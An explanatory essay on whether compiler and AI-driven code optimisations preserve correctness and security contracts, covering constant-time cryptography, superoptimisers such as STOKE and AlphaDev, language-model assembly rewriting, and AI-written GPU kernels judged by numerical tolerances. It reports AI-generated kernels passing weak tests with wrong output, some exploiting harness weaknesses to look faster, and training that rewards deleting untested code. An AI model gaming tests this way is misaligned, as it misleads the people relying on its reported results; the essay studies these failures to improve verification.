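The evidence is much stronger for cryptographic libraries, whose developers deliberately write constant-time code. Instead of branching on a secret bit, they compute both possible results and choose between them with a mask:

```
mask = all ones if bit is 1, all zeros if bit is 0
result = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask)
```

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, tested whether this style survives compilation. They compiled eight widely used libraries for six processor architectures, with many versions of GCC and LLVM and up to seven optimisation levels. They then ran each program in an emulator with different secret keys and everything else fixed, so any difference in the sequence of instructions or memory addresses had to come from the key. They filtered out leaks already in the source code, using a list they had made by hand.

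Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled successfully, 429 (7.5%) had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one memory access that did. Leaks were more common on less popular architectures such as MIPS and RISC-V than on 64-bit x86 and ARM. Eight runs per test can miss rare leaks, so the true numbers may be higher. But Schneider and colleagues did not check whether an attacker could exploit each leak, and some may reveal very little.

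The affected libraries included HACL*, whose developers had formally verified that its code has no such leaks. Their guarantee applies to an intermediate form of the program, not the finished binary. One HACL* function uses masks to choose between two numbers. On RISC-V and 32-bit x86, several versions of LLVM replaced the masking with a branch. On 32-bit ARM, LLVM used the secret to calculate which of the two numbers to load, so the memory address revealed the choice.

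The style is also fragile. Schneider and colleagues tested another common piece of cryptographic code that uses masks, from an implementation of Poly1305, and it stayed constant-time under every compiler they tried. But when they made seemingly harmless changes, such as moving the mask calculation into its own function, compilers introduced leaks.

*Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (2025) likewise reports that code which appears safe in the source only sometimes produces safe binaries. However, its analysis supported the claims of two libraries, BearSSL and libsodium, though Schneider and colleagues found compiler-made leaks in both. Differences in the compilers and architectures tested probably explain some of this disagreement, since libsodium had only two flagged leaks in the larger Schneider study.

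In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) traced the leaks to individual optimisation passes. One leak was in BearSSL's RSA code, which reads every entry of a table and uses a mask to keep only the one it needs, so that the memory accesses don't reveal which entry that was. LLVM 18 undoes this protection when it optimises the code.

1. One pass recognises the mask as a choice between the table entry and zero, and writes it as a `select` instruction. This is still safe, because x86 processors have a conditional move, which makes such a choice without branching.
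2. Loop unswitching notices that the choice doesn't change within the inner loop. It moves the test outside and skips the loop for every entry except the secret one. The program now branches on the secret.
3. If the user turns off unswitching, the vectoriser processes several numbers at once. x86 has no conditional move for vectors, so LLVM produces a branch.
4. If the user also turns off vectorisation, LLVM's x86 back-end converts the conditional move into a branch, since this could save a memory load.

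The leak disappears only when all three later optimisations are off. In a similar loop elsewhere in BearSSL, unrolling and vectorising happened to restore the original mask arithmetic. LLVM 12 introduced neither leak, so upgrading the compiler was enough to make unchanged source code unsafe.

Turning off these passes removed every leak that the compiler had introduced into Geimer and Maurice's constant-time test programs. With LLVM, BearSSL ran 3.3% slower on average, or 0.8% slower if vectorisation stayed on, and MbedTLS, the other library they measured, ran less than 1% slower. With GCC, the slowdowns were about 1% or less. The results varied too much between operations for these differences to be significant. But turning off these passes doesn't guarantee that a program is free of leaks, because other passes may cause leaks that the tests missed, and the next version of the compiler may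 add new ones.

### Proving that compilation preserves constant time

Guaranteeing that a constant-time source program compiles to a constant-time program requires a stronger theorem about the compiler than one about equal output. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues proved such a theorem for a modified CompCert in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (2020).

This theorem doesn't require the two programs to have the same leaks, so it allows some optimisations. Suppose the compiler removes a redundant memory access. The list of addresses gets shorter in the same way for every secret, so two runs that matched before still match. But if the compiler replaces a mask with a branch, two runs that used to match can now take different paths, and the proof fails.

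The usual simulation proof relates one run of the source to one run of the target. This is not enough for constant time, which is a property of two runs, so the proof has to relate two runs of the source to two runs of the target. For many passes, it is enough to show that the target's leaks can be worked out from the source's leaks alone, because equal leaks in the source then give equal leaks in the target. Barthe and colleagues developed several methods of differing generality and reused as much of CompCert's existing proof as they could. They applied the most general method sparingly because it was the hardest to use.

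They also had to change the compiler, adjusting the CompCert passes that did not preserve constant time and adding support for conditional moves. They describe the changes as mild. The larger drawback for most users would be CompCert itself, which supports fewer architectures than GCC or LLVM and produces slower code. Geimer and Maurice give these as reasons why such compilers remain rare in practice.

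Jasmin is a programming language for cryptography with its own verified compiler, and its developers can require more of the source code than a C compiler can. In *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (2025), Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues extend the idea to *speculative* execution, in which a processor starts on instructions before it knows whether they are needed. They proved that a small compiler modelled on some of Jasmin's critical passes preserves this stricter form of constant time, but the proof does not cover the full Jasmin compiler. They also corrected Jasmin's tool for checking source code, and found that all the existing cryptographic code in Jasmin could be fixed with minimal impact.

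Both theorems also rely on a model of what an attacker can observe. Pornin (2025) argues in *Constant-Time Code* that constant-time coding is, or will soon be, infeasible in general.

### Who should state the security requirement

Compiler developers consistently answer these complaints by saying that the source code never stated the requirement. D'Silva and colleagues cite a GCC developer who said, in reply to a bug report, that the compiler tries to preserve only the meaning of C as the ISO standard defines it. Geimer and Maurice report that when people asked for a way to make LLVM keep a choice free of branches, the preferred answer was to use inline assembly, which means writing the processor's instructions by hand within the C program.

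The developers are right that C has no way to mark a variable as secret, and a compiler cannot tell a wipe that protects a password from a useless write left behind by another optimisation. Preserving every such write would make ordinary programs slower for no benefit.

It is unrealistic to expect programmers to deal with compiler-introduced security bugs themselves. Xu and colleagues surveyed 62 people with an average of seven years' experience in C, and only 42% knew that compilers could create security bugs by assuming that undefined behaviour never happens. Experts have trouble too. Linux developers replaced one vulnerable memory wipe with a special function, `memzero_explicit`, and then had to repair it twice, once because of an optimisation in GCC and once because of Clang. Inline assembly is another option, but it needs a separate version for each architecture, and Geimer and Maurice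 mention a compiler that optimised even the inline assembly.

The better solution is to let programmers state the requirement in the source code. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes `__builtin_ct_select`, a new operation that chooses between two values and that the compiler must not turn into a branch. The changes to LLVM were still under review in December 2025. An earlier attempt to add a similar operation ended up unmaintained. The new operation deals with timing leaks from branches, so it would not protect a memory wipe or an overflow check.

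### Evidence from AI-optimised code

AI optimisers are likely to remove such protections, because code runs faster without them and still gives the right output. A loop that keeps the fastest version passing its tests would select a password comparison that stops early and a function that doesn't wipe secrets from memory. Ye and colleagues require their coding agents to prove equivalence on every input, but such a proof would not rule out either version unless its definition of equivalence included timing and leftover memory.

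But no published study seems to measure how often this happens. The nearest work uses AI to speed up cryptography, and its security checks mostly address other problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites code with language models and measures the results, to speed up calculations on encrypted data. An automatic check tests whether the encryption's parameters give at least 128-bit security, but this covers the strength of the mathematics, not leaks from the code. Timing is probably a smaller worry there because the computer doing the calculation doesn't need the secret key.

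Timing matters more in *Accelerating Post-Quantum Cryptography via LLM-Driven Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026), in which a language model designed circuits for a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. One circuit ran 1.86 times as fast as the software version. The paper treats constant time as "a design intent rather than a formally verified property" and leaves formal verification and leakage tests to future work.

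Studies of cryptographic code that AI models write from scratch have a similar gap. *CIPHER* (2026) found vulnerabilities in 56–89% of such code even when the prompt asked for security. However, it analyses Python programs without running them, so it cannot detect side channels.

Asking a model to review the code may not help much either. *QuArch* (2025), a set of test questions about computer architecture, includes a function that looks for duplicates in a secret list and is meant to avoid timing leaks. The model tested classified it as safe. Its answer missed that the program evaluates part of a condition only when an earlier part is true, so the running time depends on the data. This is one example from an older model, and current models may do better.

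## Superoptimisers, from instruction search to AlphaDev and Mirage

Superoptimisers, programs that try many versions of a piece of code and keep the fastest one that passes a check, are decades older than language models. Write T for the original code, the target, and R for a rewrite. A superoptimiser tries to

minimise time(R)  subject to  R ≡ T,

where R ≡ T means that the two give the same outputs for every permitted input.

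The main obstacle to superoptimisation is the number of possible programs. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes how Massalin's original superoptimiser tried instruction sequences in order of length and took the first that matched the target on a set of tests. It reached sequences of 12 instructions, but only because the search was restricted to 10–15 kinds of instruction, while 64-bit x86 processors have nearly 400. A later system by Bansal could replace sequences of up to six instructions with sequences of up to three. Souper works on LLVM's intermediate representation rather than machine code, and looks for short rewrites that LLVM misses.

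### How STOKE searches

Schkufza and colleagues gave up on trying every program. Their superoptimiser, STOKE, makes random changes and uses a cost function to decide which to keep:

cost(R) = eq(R, T) + perf(R).

The first term is zero if R and T are equivalent and grows as R becomes more wrong. The second estimates R's running time by adding up the average time each instruction takes. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) weights the two terms to set how much correctness counts relative to speed.

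A solver could decide exactly whether R and T are equivalent, but on STOKE's benchmarks it completed well under 100 comparisons a second, while STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests a second. During the search, eq therefore counts the output bits that R gets wrong on the tests and adds penalties for crashes and for reading undefined registers or memory. STOKE uses the solver only when a candidate appears correct on the tests.

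1. STOKE runs the target on random inputs and records 32 test cases.
2. It starts from the target or from a random list of instructions.
3. It proposes one random change. This can give an instruction a different operation or operand, swap two instructions, or replace or delete one.
4. It runs the changed program on the tests and computes the cost.
5. If the cost falls, STOKE accepts the change. If the cost rises from c to c′, it accepts with probability exp(−β(c′ − c)). With STOKE's setting of β = 0.1, it accepts a rise of 10 about 37% of the time and a rise of 50 less than 1% of the time.
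6. If a candidate passes every test, a validator asks a solver to prove it equivalent to the target. A counterexample becomes a new test.
7. At the end, STOKE measures the real running time of the candidates whose cost is within 20% of the lowest, and returns the fastest.

Step 5 lets the search pass through incorrect programs, which is often necessary. One of Schkufza and colleagues' benchmarks is a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a cryptographic library. GCC's best version splits one wide multiplication into four parts and combines the results. STOKE found an 11-instruction version that uses a single wide multiplication. It was 1.6 times as fast as GCC's and slightly faster than the library's handwritten assembly. No sequence of short, correct rewrites leads from GCC's version to this one, so an optimiser that kept the program correct at every small step would not have found it.

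The search works best when a partly correct program gets a partly correct answer. STOKE gives credit for the right value in the wrong register. But for some functions, a program can score well without being close to correct. A function that rounds a number up to the next power of two has an output with a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test. STOKE could not build this function from random instructions, though it could improve an existing version.

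STOKE also cannot handle loops. Given a loop that doubles every number in a linked list, it could optimise only the body. Its version loaded a pointer from memory and stored it back on every iteration, while GCC kept the pointer in a register and produced faster code. When the body is optimised on its own, it presumably has to leave the pointer in memory, because the next iteration reads it from there.

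### The contract is the list of inputs and outputs

A superoptimiser needs a specification of which results matter. STOKE compares only the two programs' *live outputs*, the registers and memory locations that later code will read, and assumes that both programs start with the same *live inputs*. A rewrite may leave any value in the other registers. The lists of live inputs and outputs are therefore the fragment's contract, and the proof in step 6 is only as reliable as those lists.

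Condition flags are easy to leave out. An x86 addition sets a carry flag if the sum is too large for the register, and the next instruction can use the flag to add numbers that span two registers:

```
add lo, x     (lo = lo + x, and set the carry flag)
adc hi, 0     (hi = hi + carry)
```

A superoptimiser given the first line, with `lo` as the only listed output, may replace `add` with `lea`, which can compute the same sum but doesn't change the flags. The two instructions produce the same `lo` for every input, so a validator would approve the change. Suppose for simplicity that each register holds 8 bits. If `lo` is 200 and `x` is 100, the sum is 300, so `lo` should become 44 and the carry should add 1 to `hi`. The new code also puts 44 in `lo`, but it adds to `hi` whatever carry an earlier instruction left. If that carry was 0, the result is too small by 256.

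The contract's assumptions about inputs matter just as much. STOKE's multiplication routine contains the instruction `mov edx, edx`, which copies the lower half of a register onto itself and, on x86-64, sets the upper half to zero. If the contract had specified that the upper half was already zero, STOKE could have deleted the instruction, and the routine would then have failed for any caller that left a nonzero value there.

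STOKE's validator also assumes that code accesses the stack only at fixed offsets from the stack pointer, which makes the solver's problem manageable. The proof would not cover a program that also wrote to the stack through another pointer.

### AlphaDev's shorter sorting routines

DeepMind's AlphaDev guides its search with a neural network instead of making random changes. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it treats programming as a game in which each move adds one assembly instruction, with rewards for correct output and speed. The researchers used it to find routines that sort a few numbers at a time, which larger sorting functions call repeatedly.

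The usual way to sort three numbers A, B and C takes three compare-and-swap steps. The first orders B and C, the second orders A and C, and the third orders A and B. AlphaDev saved an instruction in the last two steps.

| Position | Original last two steps | AlphaDev's version |
|---|---|---|
| First | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Second | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
| Third | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

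The change is correct because the first step has already ensured that B ≤ C, so C can be the smallest number only if B equals it. Without that step the change fails. Take A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1. AlphaDev's version gives

min(2, 3) = 2,  max(min(2, 1), 3) = 3,  max(2, 1) = 2.

The output is 2, 3, 2, which is missing the 1. The original steps give 1, 3, 2, which is also out of order but contains all three numbers. In the complete routine, the first step swaps the 3 and the 1, so the last two steps receive A = 2, B = 1 and C = 3 and correctly return 1, 2, 3.

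Like the caller of `pick`, the shortcut depends on a fact about neighbouring code, but here that code is in the same short routine. Anyone who moved the last two steps elsewhere would have to check again that B ≤ C. AlphaDev found a similar saving, which relies on D ≥ min(A, C), in a routine for eight numbers.

### How far AlphaDev's tests amount to a proof

AlphaDev checked its sorting routines only by running them, but for three, four and five numbers the tests were as conclusive as a proof. The routines can only copy and compare numbers, so their behaviour depends only on the relative order of the inputs. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, and Mankowitz and colleagues tested all of them.

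| Numbers to sort | Instructions saved over the best human version | Possible orders, with ties | Sequences of 0s and 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 3 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 7 | 2 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 1 | 545,835 | 256 |

Testing every order became too slow for six or more numbers. Testing only sequences of 0s and 1s would be faster, but it isn't enough to verify assembly code. By a classic theorem, a network of compare-and-swap steps that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts every sequence of numbers. The theorem doesn't apply to assembly code, because a conditional move can copy a value that had nothing to do with the comparison. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1.

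They proved that the shortcut works under an extra condition. Whenever a comparison on 0s and 1s ends in a tie, the conditional moves that depend on it must involve only values equal to the tied ones. Tests on 0s and 1s alone can check this condition, so AlphaDev needed 64 tests for six numbers instead of 4,683.

Mankowitz and colleagues checked AlphaDev's other main result less carefully. This routine decodes integers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format and is about three times as fast as the human version on single values, but they tested it on only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses.

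Two of the published programs, the 28- and 29-instruction routines for sorting four numbers, also have an incomplete contract. Each is a short assembly routine inside a C++ function, with a list of the registers it overwrites. The compiler uses this list to avoid keeping other values in those registers. Both routines overwrite register `r10d` but leave it off the list. They sort correctly on their own, but if the compiler copied one into a larger function and was keeping another variable in `r10d`, that variable would change without warning. A test that calls only the sorting routine could easily miss this.

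LLVM's C++ library, libc++, adopted versions of AlphaDev's sorting routines that Mankowitz and colleagues had rewritten in C++, where the compiler assigns the registers. These were up to 70% faster for sorting five numbers and about 1.7% faster for arrays of more than 250,000. But sorting floating-point arrays of 256 or more numbers became up to 1.2% slower on an Intel Skylake processor.

### When the caller's comparison function is inconsistent

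C++ lets callers of a sorting function supply their own rule for which of two items comes first. The rule has to be consistent. For example, if X comes before Y and Y before Z, then X must come before Z. If the rule is inconsistent, the C++ standard leaves the behaviour undefined.

AlphaDev's shortcut shows why an optimised sort can behave worse than a simple one when a caller breaks this rule. Suppose rock comes before paper, paper before scissors, and scissors before rock. Let A be scissors, B rock and C paper. The first step leaves B and C alone, since rock comes before paper. The formulas in AlphaDev's version then give

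min(scissors, rock) = scissors,
max(min(scissors, paper), rock) = paper,
max(scissors, paper) = scissors.

The rock is missing from the output, and scissors appears twice. A sort that only swaps items can put them in a strange order, but it cannot lose one. Both versions meet the contract, because the contract does not cover inconsistent comparison rules.

This example follows from the formulas and is not a reported bug. libc++ limits its branch-free sorts to built-in number types with the standard comparisons, so they don't run with a caller's own comparison rule. But a floating-point array can contain NaN ("not a number"), and every less-than comparison with NaN is false, which makes the standard comparison inconsistent too. Whether a particular routine would lose a value depends on which comparisons its code makes and which it infers.

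### Mirage: searching several levels of a GPU program

STOKE and AlphaDev optimise a few dozen instructions at most. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies superoptimisation to tensor programs, the large array calculations that make up neural networks. A GPU runs such a program as a series of kernels. Each kernel divides its work among blocks of threads, and the threads in a block share a small, fast memory. Separate kernels can pass data only through the GPU's much slower main memory.

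Most optimisers either rearrange the mathematics and use existing kernels, or keep the mathematics fixed and look for a better way to run it. Mirage searches for both at once, and can create new kernels. One of its examples is a normalisation step followed by a matrix multiplication, which is common in language models. The first kernel computes

Yᵢ = Xᵢ·Gᵢ / RMS(X),

where RMS(X) is the root mean square of the whole input. The second multiplies Y by a matrix W:

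Zₖ = Σᵢ Yᵢ·Wᵢₖ.

RMS(X) is the same for every *i*, so the division can wait until the end:

Zₖ = (Σᵢ Xᵢ·Gᵢ·Wᵢₖ) / RMS(X).

One kernel can now compute this sum and the root mean square together, without storing Y in main memory. Mirage's version was 1.9 times as fast as existing handwritten kernels on an Nvidia A100 and 1.6 times as fast on an H100. Optimising either original kernel alone could not have produced this improvement, because it comes from removing the boundary between them.

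Mirage shortens its search by discarding partial programs that cannot lead to the target. For X·Z + Y·Z, it keeps a program that starts with X + Y, because (X + Y)·Z gives the right answer, but it drops one that starts with X·Y. For the normalisation example, this reduced the search from more than ten hours to 28 seconds. Searches for harder programs take up to four hours.

### Mirage's equivalence test and its error bound

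Random tests usually prove little, because a program may fail on one rare input. Polynomials are an exception, because two different polynomials agree at only a small share of points. For example, a program that computes (x + y)² and one that computes x² + y² differ by 2xy. Mirage uses whole numbers modulo a prime, such as 227, where 2xy is zero only if x or y is zero. A random test would therefore miss the error less than 1% of the time. This arithmetic is also exact, so rounding cannot make two equivalent programs look different.

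Wu and colleagues extended the method to what they call LAX programs. These may contain division, exponentials and linear operations such as matrix multiplication, but any path from an input to an output may include at most one exponential. This covers many parts of a language model but leaves out common functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To handle exponentials, Mirage uses a second prime, q, which must divide p − 1. It does arithmetic modulo q inside the exponent and modulo p everywhere else.

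Equivalent programs always pass. For two that differ, let *k* be the number of separate exponential terms in the difference between their formulas. The probability that they pass one test is at most

1 − 1/k + o(1/k),

where the last term becomes negligible next to 1/k as *k* grows. For *k* = 10 this is about 90%, which is almost no guarantee. Repeating the test makes it strong: about k·ln(1/δ) tests bring the probability of error down to δ. With *k* = 10, an error rate of one in a million takes roughly 140 tests.

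Wu and colleagues evaluated a version of Mirage that runs one test, with p = 227 and q = 113. The theorem also requires d·k⁴ < q, where *d* is the highest degree of the polynomials, so with q = 113 it applies only when *k* is 3 or less. Attention, the operation a language model uses to relate words to one another, computes an exponential for every pair of positions, so it would normally be far outside this range. Wu and colleagues saw no incorrect program pass, and the test compares every element of the output, which should catch many errors that the bound does not account for. They planned to add a final check with the full guarantee for the best program found. The method could achieve the theorem's bound with that check, but the published speedups were obtained without it.

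Those speedups were 1.1–2.9 times over the best existing system on six benchmarks, and 1.1–1.9 times over PyTorch for whole models.

Even the full test would cover only the formulas. After the test, Mirage sets the layout of data in memory, orders the operations, inserts the points where threads must wait for one another, and generates the GPU code. A mistake in any of these steps could produce wrong results from a correct formula. The test also doesn't account for rounding, and dividing at the end instead of the beginning can change the last digits of a result.

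### CryptOpt: random search with a proved checker

CryptOpt (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) combines random search with a much stronger final check. It optimises the arithmetic behind elliptic-curve cryptography, which consists of long sequences of operations without branches or loops. Its random changes reorder independent operations or pick different instructions for them, so, unlike STOKE, it doesn't need to pass through incorrect programs. It then times each candidate on the actual processor.

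After CryptOpt's search, a checker compares the assembly code with the original program. A Rocq proof guarantees that the two are equivalent whenever the checker accepts, so users don't have to trust the search, as with CompCert's register allocator. STOKE's users, by contrast, have to trust the solver and the code that translates instructions into formulas. CryptOpt gets this assurance by limiting itself to a narrow class of programs. These few routines are a good target because cryptographic libraries call them constantly and an error in one can be disastrous.

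### Language models that rewrite assembly

In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) asked language models to improve assembly code that GCC had already optimised at its highest setting. Programs in earlier superoptimisation problem sets had 2–15 instructions and no loops, because that was what formal verification could handle. Wei and colleagues collected 8,072 programs with loops, averaging 130 lines, and accepted a rewrite if it passed the tests.

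The best of 23 existing models, Claude Opus 4, passed all the tests on 51.5% of the 200 evaluation programs. Wei and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with a reward equal to the speedup if every test passed and zero otherwise.

| Model | Passed all tests | Average speedup over GCC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before training | 61.4% | 1.10× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43× |
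| SuperCoder (Qwen after training) | 95.0% | 1.46× |

The averages count every failed rewrite as a speedup of 1, since a user could go back to GCC's version. Among rewrites that passed, Claude's average speedup works out at about 1.8 and SuperCoder's at about 1.5, so SuperCoder's higher overall average comes from failing less often.

The 95% is the share of rewrites that passed the tests. On average, the tests covered 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches in the original programs. The models never saw the tests, which makes it harder to deliberately tailor a rewrite to them, but training would still reward deleting a branch that no test takes. Wei and colleagues did not try to prove the rewrites equivalent to the originals, so it is unclear how many of the 95% are wrong on some input.

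Optimising whole programs avoided the need to list which registers matter, because a complete program's contract is its input and output. A GPU kernel's contract is broader, since the kernel also has to fit the software that launches it. *AsmEvo* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip maker AMD in which a language-model agent edits compiled kernels without their source code.

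AsmEvo handles most of the contract mechanically. It keeps the layout of the kernel's arguments fixed, scans each edited version for the registers and memory it uses, and updates the kernel's declarations to match, which should prevent an omission like the one in AlphaDev's listings. Its generated tests place marked areas around each memory buffer to catch kernels that write past the end. When it combines two edits that each passed, it tests the result again because they may not work together.

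AsmEvo sped up 29 of 30 benchmark kernels, with an average speedup of 1.35× and a maximum of 3.88×. The speedups were smaller on production kernels that AMD and others had already tuned, averaging 1.09× for AMD's library and 1.18× for kernels from two systems that serve language models.

AsmEvo checks correctness by running the original and edited kernels on the same inputs and comparing the results, allowing small floating-point differences. If it cannot determine what inputs a kernel takes, it records a real call from a running application and replays it. The permitted inputs are then whatever the application sent. Liu and colleagues describe this equivalence as "empirical rather than formal", and a kernel that later receives arrays of a different shape needs new tests.

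## AI-written GPU code and numerical tolerance as a contract

AsmEvo accepts an edited GPU kernel if its results are close to the original's, and most other systems in which AI writes GPU code do the same. The permitted difference then becomes part of the kernel's contract. But the rules for combining proofs assume that a replacement either refines the original or does not, so they don't cover one whose results differ slightly.

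A GPU runs a kernel on thousands of threads at once. Each block of threads consists of warps, groups of 32 threads that advance together. Recent GPUs also have tensor cores, which multiply two small matrices in one instruction. Writing fast kernels takes expertise, and the work soon needs redoing because each new GPU generation changes these features. AI agents can now produce candidate kernels far faster than people can review them. Some agents write in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++, or in Triton, a higher-level language whose compiler decides how to divide the work among threads. Others skip the compiler and write low-level GPU instructions.

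### Why kernel tests allow a tolerance

Computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. The 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, and so does adding another 1. But adding the two 1s first gives 16,777,218. A kernel that splits a long sum among threads may add the numbers in a different order from the reference, so their results can differ in the last digits even when both are correct.

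Testers therefore compare results within a tolerance. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describes the procedure in KernelBench, the best-known benchmark for this task. It runs the candidate and a reference from the machine-learning library PyTorch on five random inputs, all of the same shape. The candidate passes if every element of the output satisfies

|candidate − reference| ≤ a + r · |reference|.

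KernelBench sets both *a* and *r* to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. The allowance *a* is fixed, which is reasonable when outputs are around 1 but far too loose when they are tiny.

### A softmax test that accepts zeros

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found a KernelBench problem where the allowance is larger than every correct answer. The problem is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

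yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

Each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average share is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The 16-bit tolerance is 0.01, roughly 4,000 times as large. A kernel that returns only zeros is wrong by about 0.0000025 per element, so it passes.

One kernel in Agarwal and colleagues' results applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of to whole rows. Each chunk added up to 1, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1, and the outputs were typically 384 times too large. They still passed the test because they were only about 0.001. KernelBench scored the kernel at 1.74 times the baseline's speed, and Agarwal and colleagues treated it as their best result for two days. Another kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283 times the baseline's speed. They investigated that one because such a speedup is physically impossible for an operation limited by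 memory speed.

An all-zero output passes four of the 60 problems they examined at the 16-bit tolerance, and two at the stricter 32-bit one. The remedy is to measure the error relative to the size of the correct output:

error = ‖candidate − reference‖ / ‖reference‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared elements. All zeros give an error of 1, and the chunked softmax gives about 383. Agarwal and colleagues set the limit at 0.02. They also check facts that must hold whatever the input, such as softmax rows adding up to 1.

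The same study suggests that most kernels from a strong model are right. Leaving out the four uninformative problems, GPT-5.6 produced correct kernels for 91.1% of the rest, and 22 of its kernels were both correct under the stricter checks and faster than PyTorch. (Some generated kernels have also exploited weaknesses in test harnesses to appear faster than they are.)

### How tolerated errors combine

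Unlike refinement, agreement within a tolerance is not transitive. If A is within 0.01 of B and B is within 0.01 of C, then A and C may differ by as much as 0.02. An agent that improves a kernel over many rounds, comparing each version only with the previous one, could drift far from the original without failing a test. Comparing every version with the original avoids this.

Running different kernels in sequence creates a harder problem, because each one receives the previous one's error as part of its input. Let *t* be the error that each kernel may add, and let *g* be the most by which a kernel can magnify an error it receives. The error after kernel *k* is then at most

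eₖ = g · eₖ₋₁ + t.

With *g* = 1 and *t* = 0.01, the bound after 100 kernels is 1. With *g* = 1.05, it is about 26. Independent rounding errors partly cancel, so with *g* = 1 the typical total error would be nearer √100 · 0.01 = 0.1. Most correct kernels are also much more accurate than their tolerance requires, and some steps in a neural network shrink errors. The worst case is therefore unlikely to come from rounding alone, but it is more plausible with a small systematic mistake, such as a sum that always comes out slightly low, because those errors are all in the same direction.

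A test on a single kernel doesn't measure *g*. It also usually supplies clean random inputs, whereas in a real model the kernel receives numbers that already contain errors from earlier kernels. Some steps have no useful *g*, such as picking the largest of several numbers, where a tiny error can change the choice and everything after it.

### Audits of kernels that had passed

Sarkar tested the usual procedure on 24 kernels, nine of which contained planted mistakes of the kind language models make. An improved test varied the input shapes, compared the results with a 64-bit calculation and used a separate tolerance for each operation and number format. It caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added one correct and one faulty kernel, and the verdicts were the same on five types of GPU.

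One planted mistake causes errors only for some input shapes. A softmax kernel processes each row in fixed-size blocks and pads the last block if the row doesn't fill it. The padding should be −∞, because exp(−∞) is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel pads with 0, so each padded entry adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. Suppose a row contains three zeros and the block holds four numbers. Each output should be 1/3, but the faulty kernel divides by 4 and returns 1/4. If the row has 256 numbers and fills its blocks exactly, there is no padding and no error. This kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with randomly chosen shapes and none of the ten with only regular shapes.

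Sarkar's results show that the improved test works, but they don't show how often models make such mistakes. They also don't show that KernelBench would have accepted all nine faulty kernels. One of the nine computes GELU, a common function in neural networks, without its factor of ½. For an input of 1, it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, an error large enough to fail KernelBench's tolerance check.

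Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, audited kernels that a model had really written. They took 2,638 from a public collection of training examples for Dr. Kernel, a model that writes GPU code, and counted a kernel as accepted if the collection recorded a speedup for it. Their verifier has twelve checks, ten of which applied to this collection. Several need no tolerance, because they ask for an exact match. Where a tolerance is necessary, they derive it from how rounding errors build up in a sum of N numbers:

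tolerance ≈ 4 · ε · √N · scale,

where ε is the relative precision of the number format and *scale* is the size of the values. For 4,096 ordinary 32-bit numbers, this comes to about 0.00003 times the scale.

Of the 2,638 kernels, 1,043 (39.5%) failed in a way that no choice of tolerance could excuse, and 62.1% broke at least one of the contract's requirements. Some of the checks failed far more often than others:

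| What the check requires | Share that failed, where the check applied |
|---|---|
| Infinities and invalid values (NaN) appear in the output wherever the reference has them | 34.2% |
| The kernel works for other input shapes | 18.1% |
| Sums of 16-bit numbers keep a 32-bit running total | 13.8% |
| Repeated runs give identical results in separate memory | 4.9% |

The headline figure depends heavily on the check in the first row. Without that check, the share of kernels that fail in ways no tolerance could excuse drops from 39.5% to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha argue that each kernel was meant as an exact replacement for a PyTorch module, so the module defines the contract, and returning an ordinary number in place of a NaN hides a fault from whoever is training the model. That is a fair reading, but the kernels may never have been meant to support such inputs, and a model that never produces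 a NaN would run correctly. The broader result is less sensitive to this check, since 42.9% of the kernels still broke some requirement without it.

One of the rejected kernels shows what a test of a single call can miss. It multiplies matrices and always returns its answer in the same piece of memory:

```
first  = multiply(A, B)
second = multiply(C, D)
use first
```

The second call overwrites the first answer, so the program uses C·D where it should use A·B. Each call on its own returns the right numbers. The collection lists this kernel with a 4.04× speedup, which came from reusing the memory.

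Shah and Shrestha also ran a version of KernelBench's test on the same kernels. The test accepted 1,487 that their verifier rejected, and rejected 14 that the verifier accepted. They traced 31 of the disputed cases by hand and found that 16 were clearly broken, eight depended on the tolerance and seven should not have counted, so the 1,487 is probably too high. A second collection, of 213 CUDA kernels from the company Sakana AI, had fewer problems. Apart from failures of numerical precision, 20.2% broke a requirement, mostly because they worked for only one shape, and only one kernel gave wrong values in the main test of results.

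### Combining the winning kernels in FastKernels

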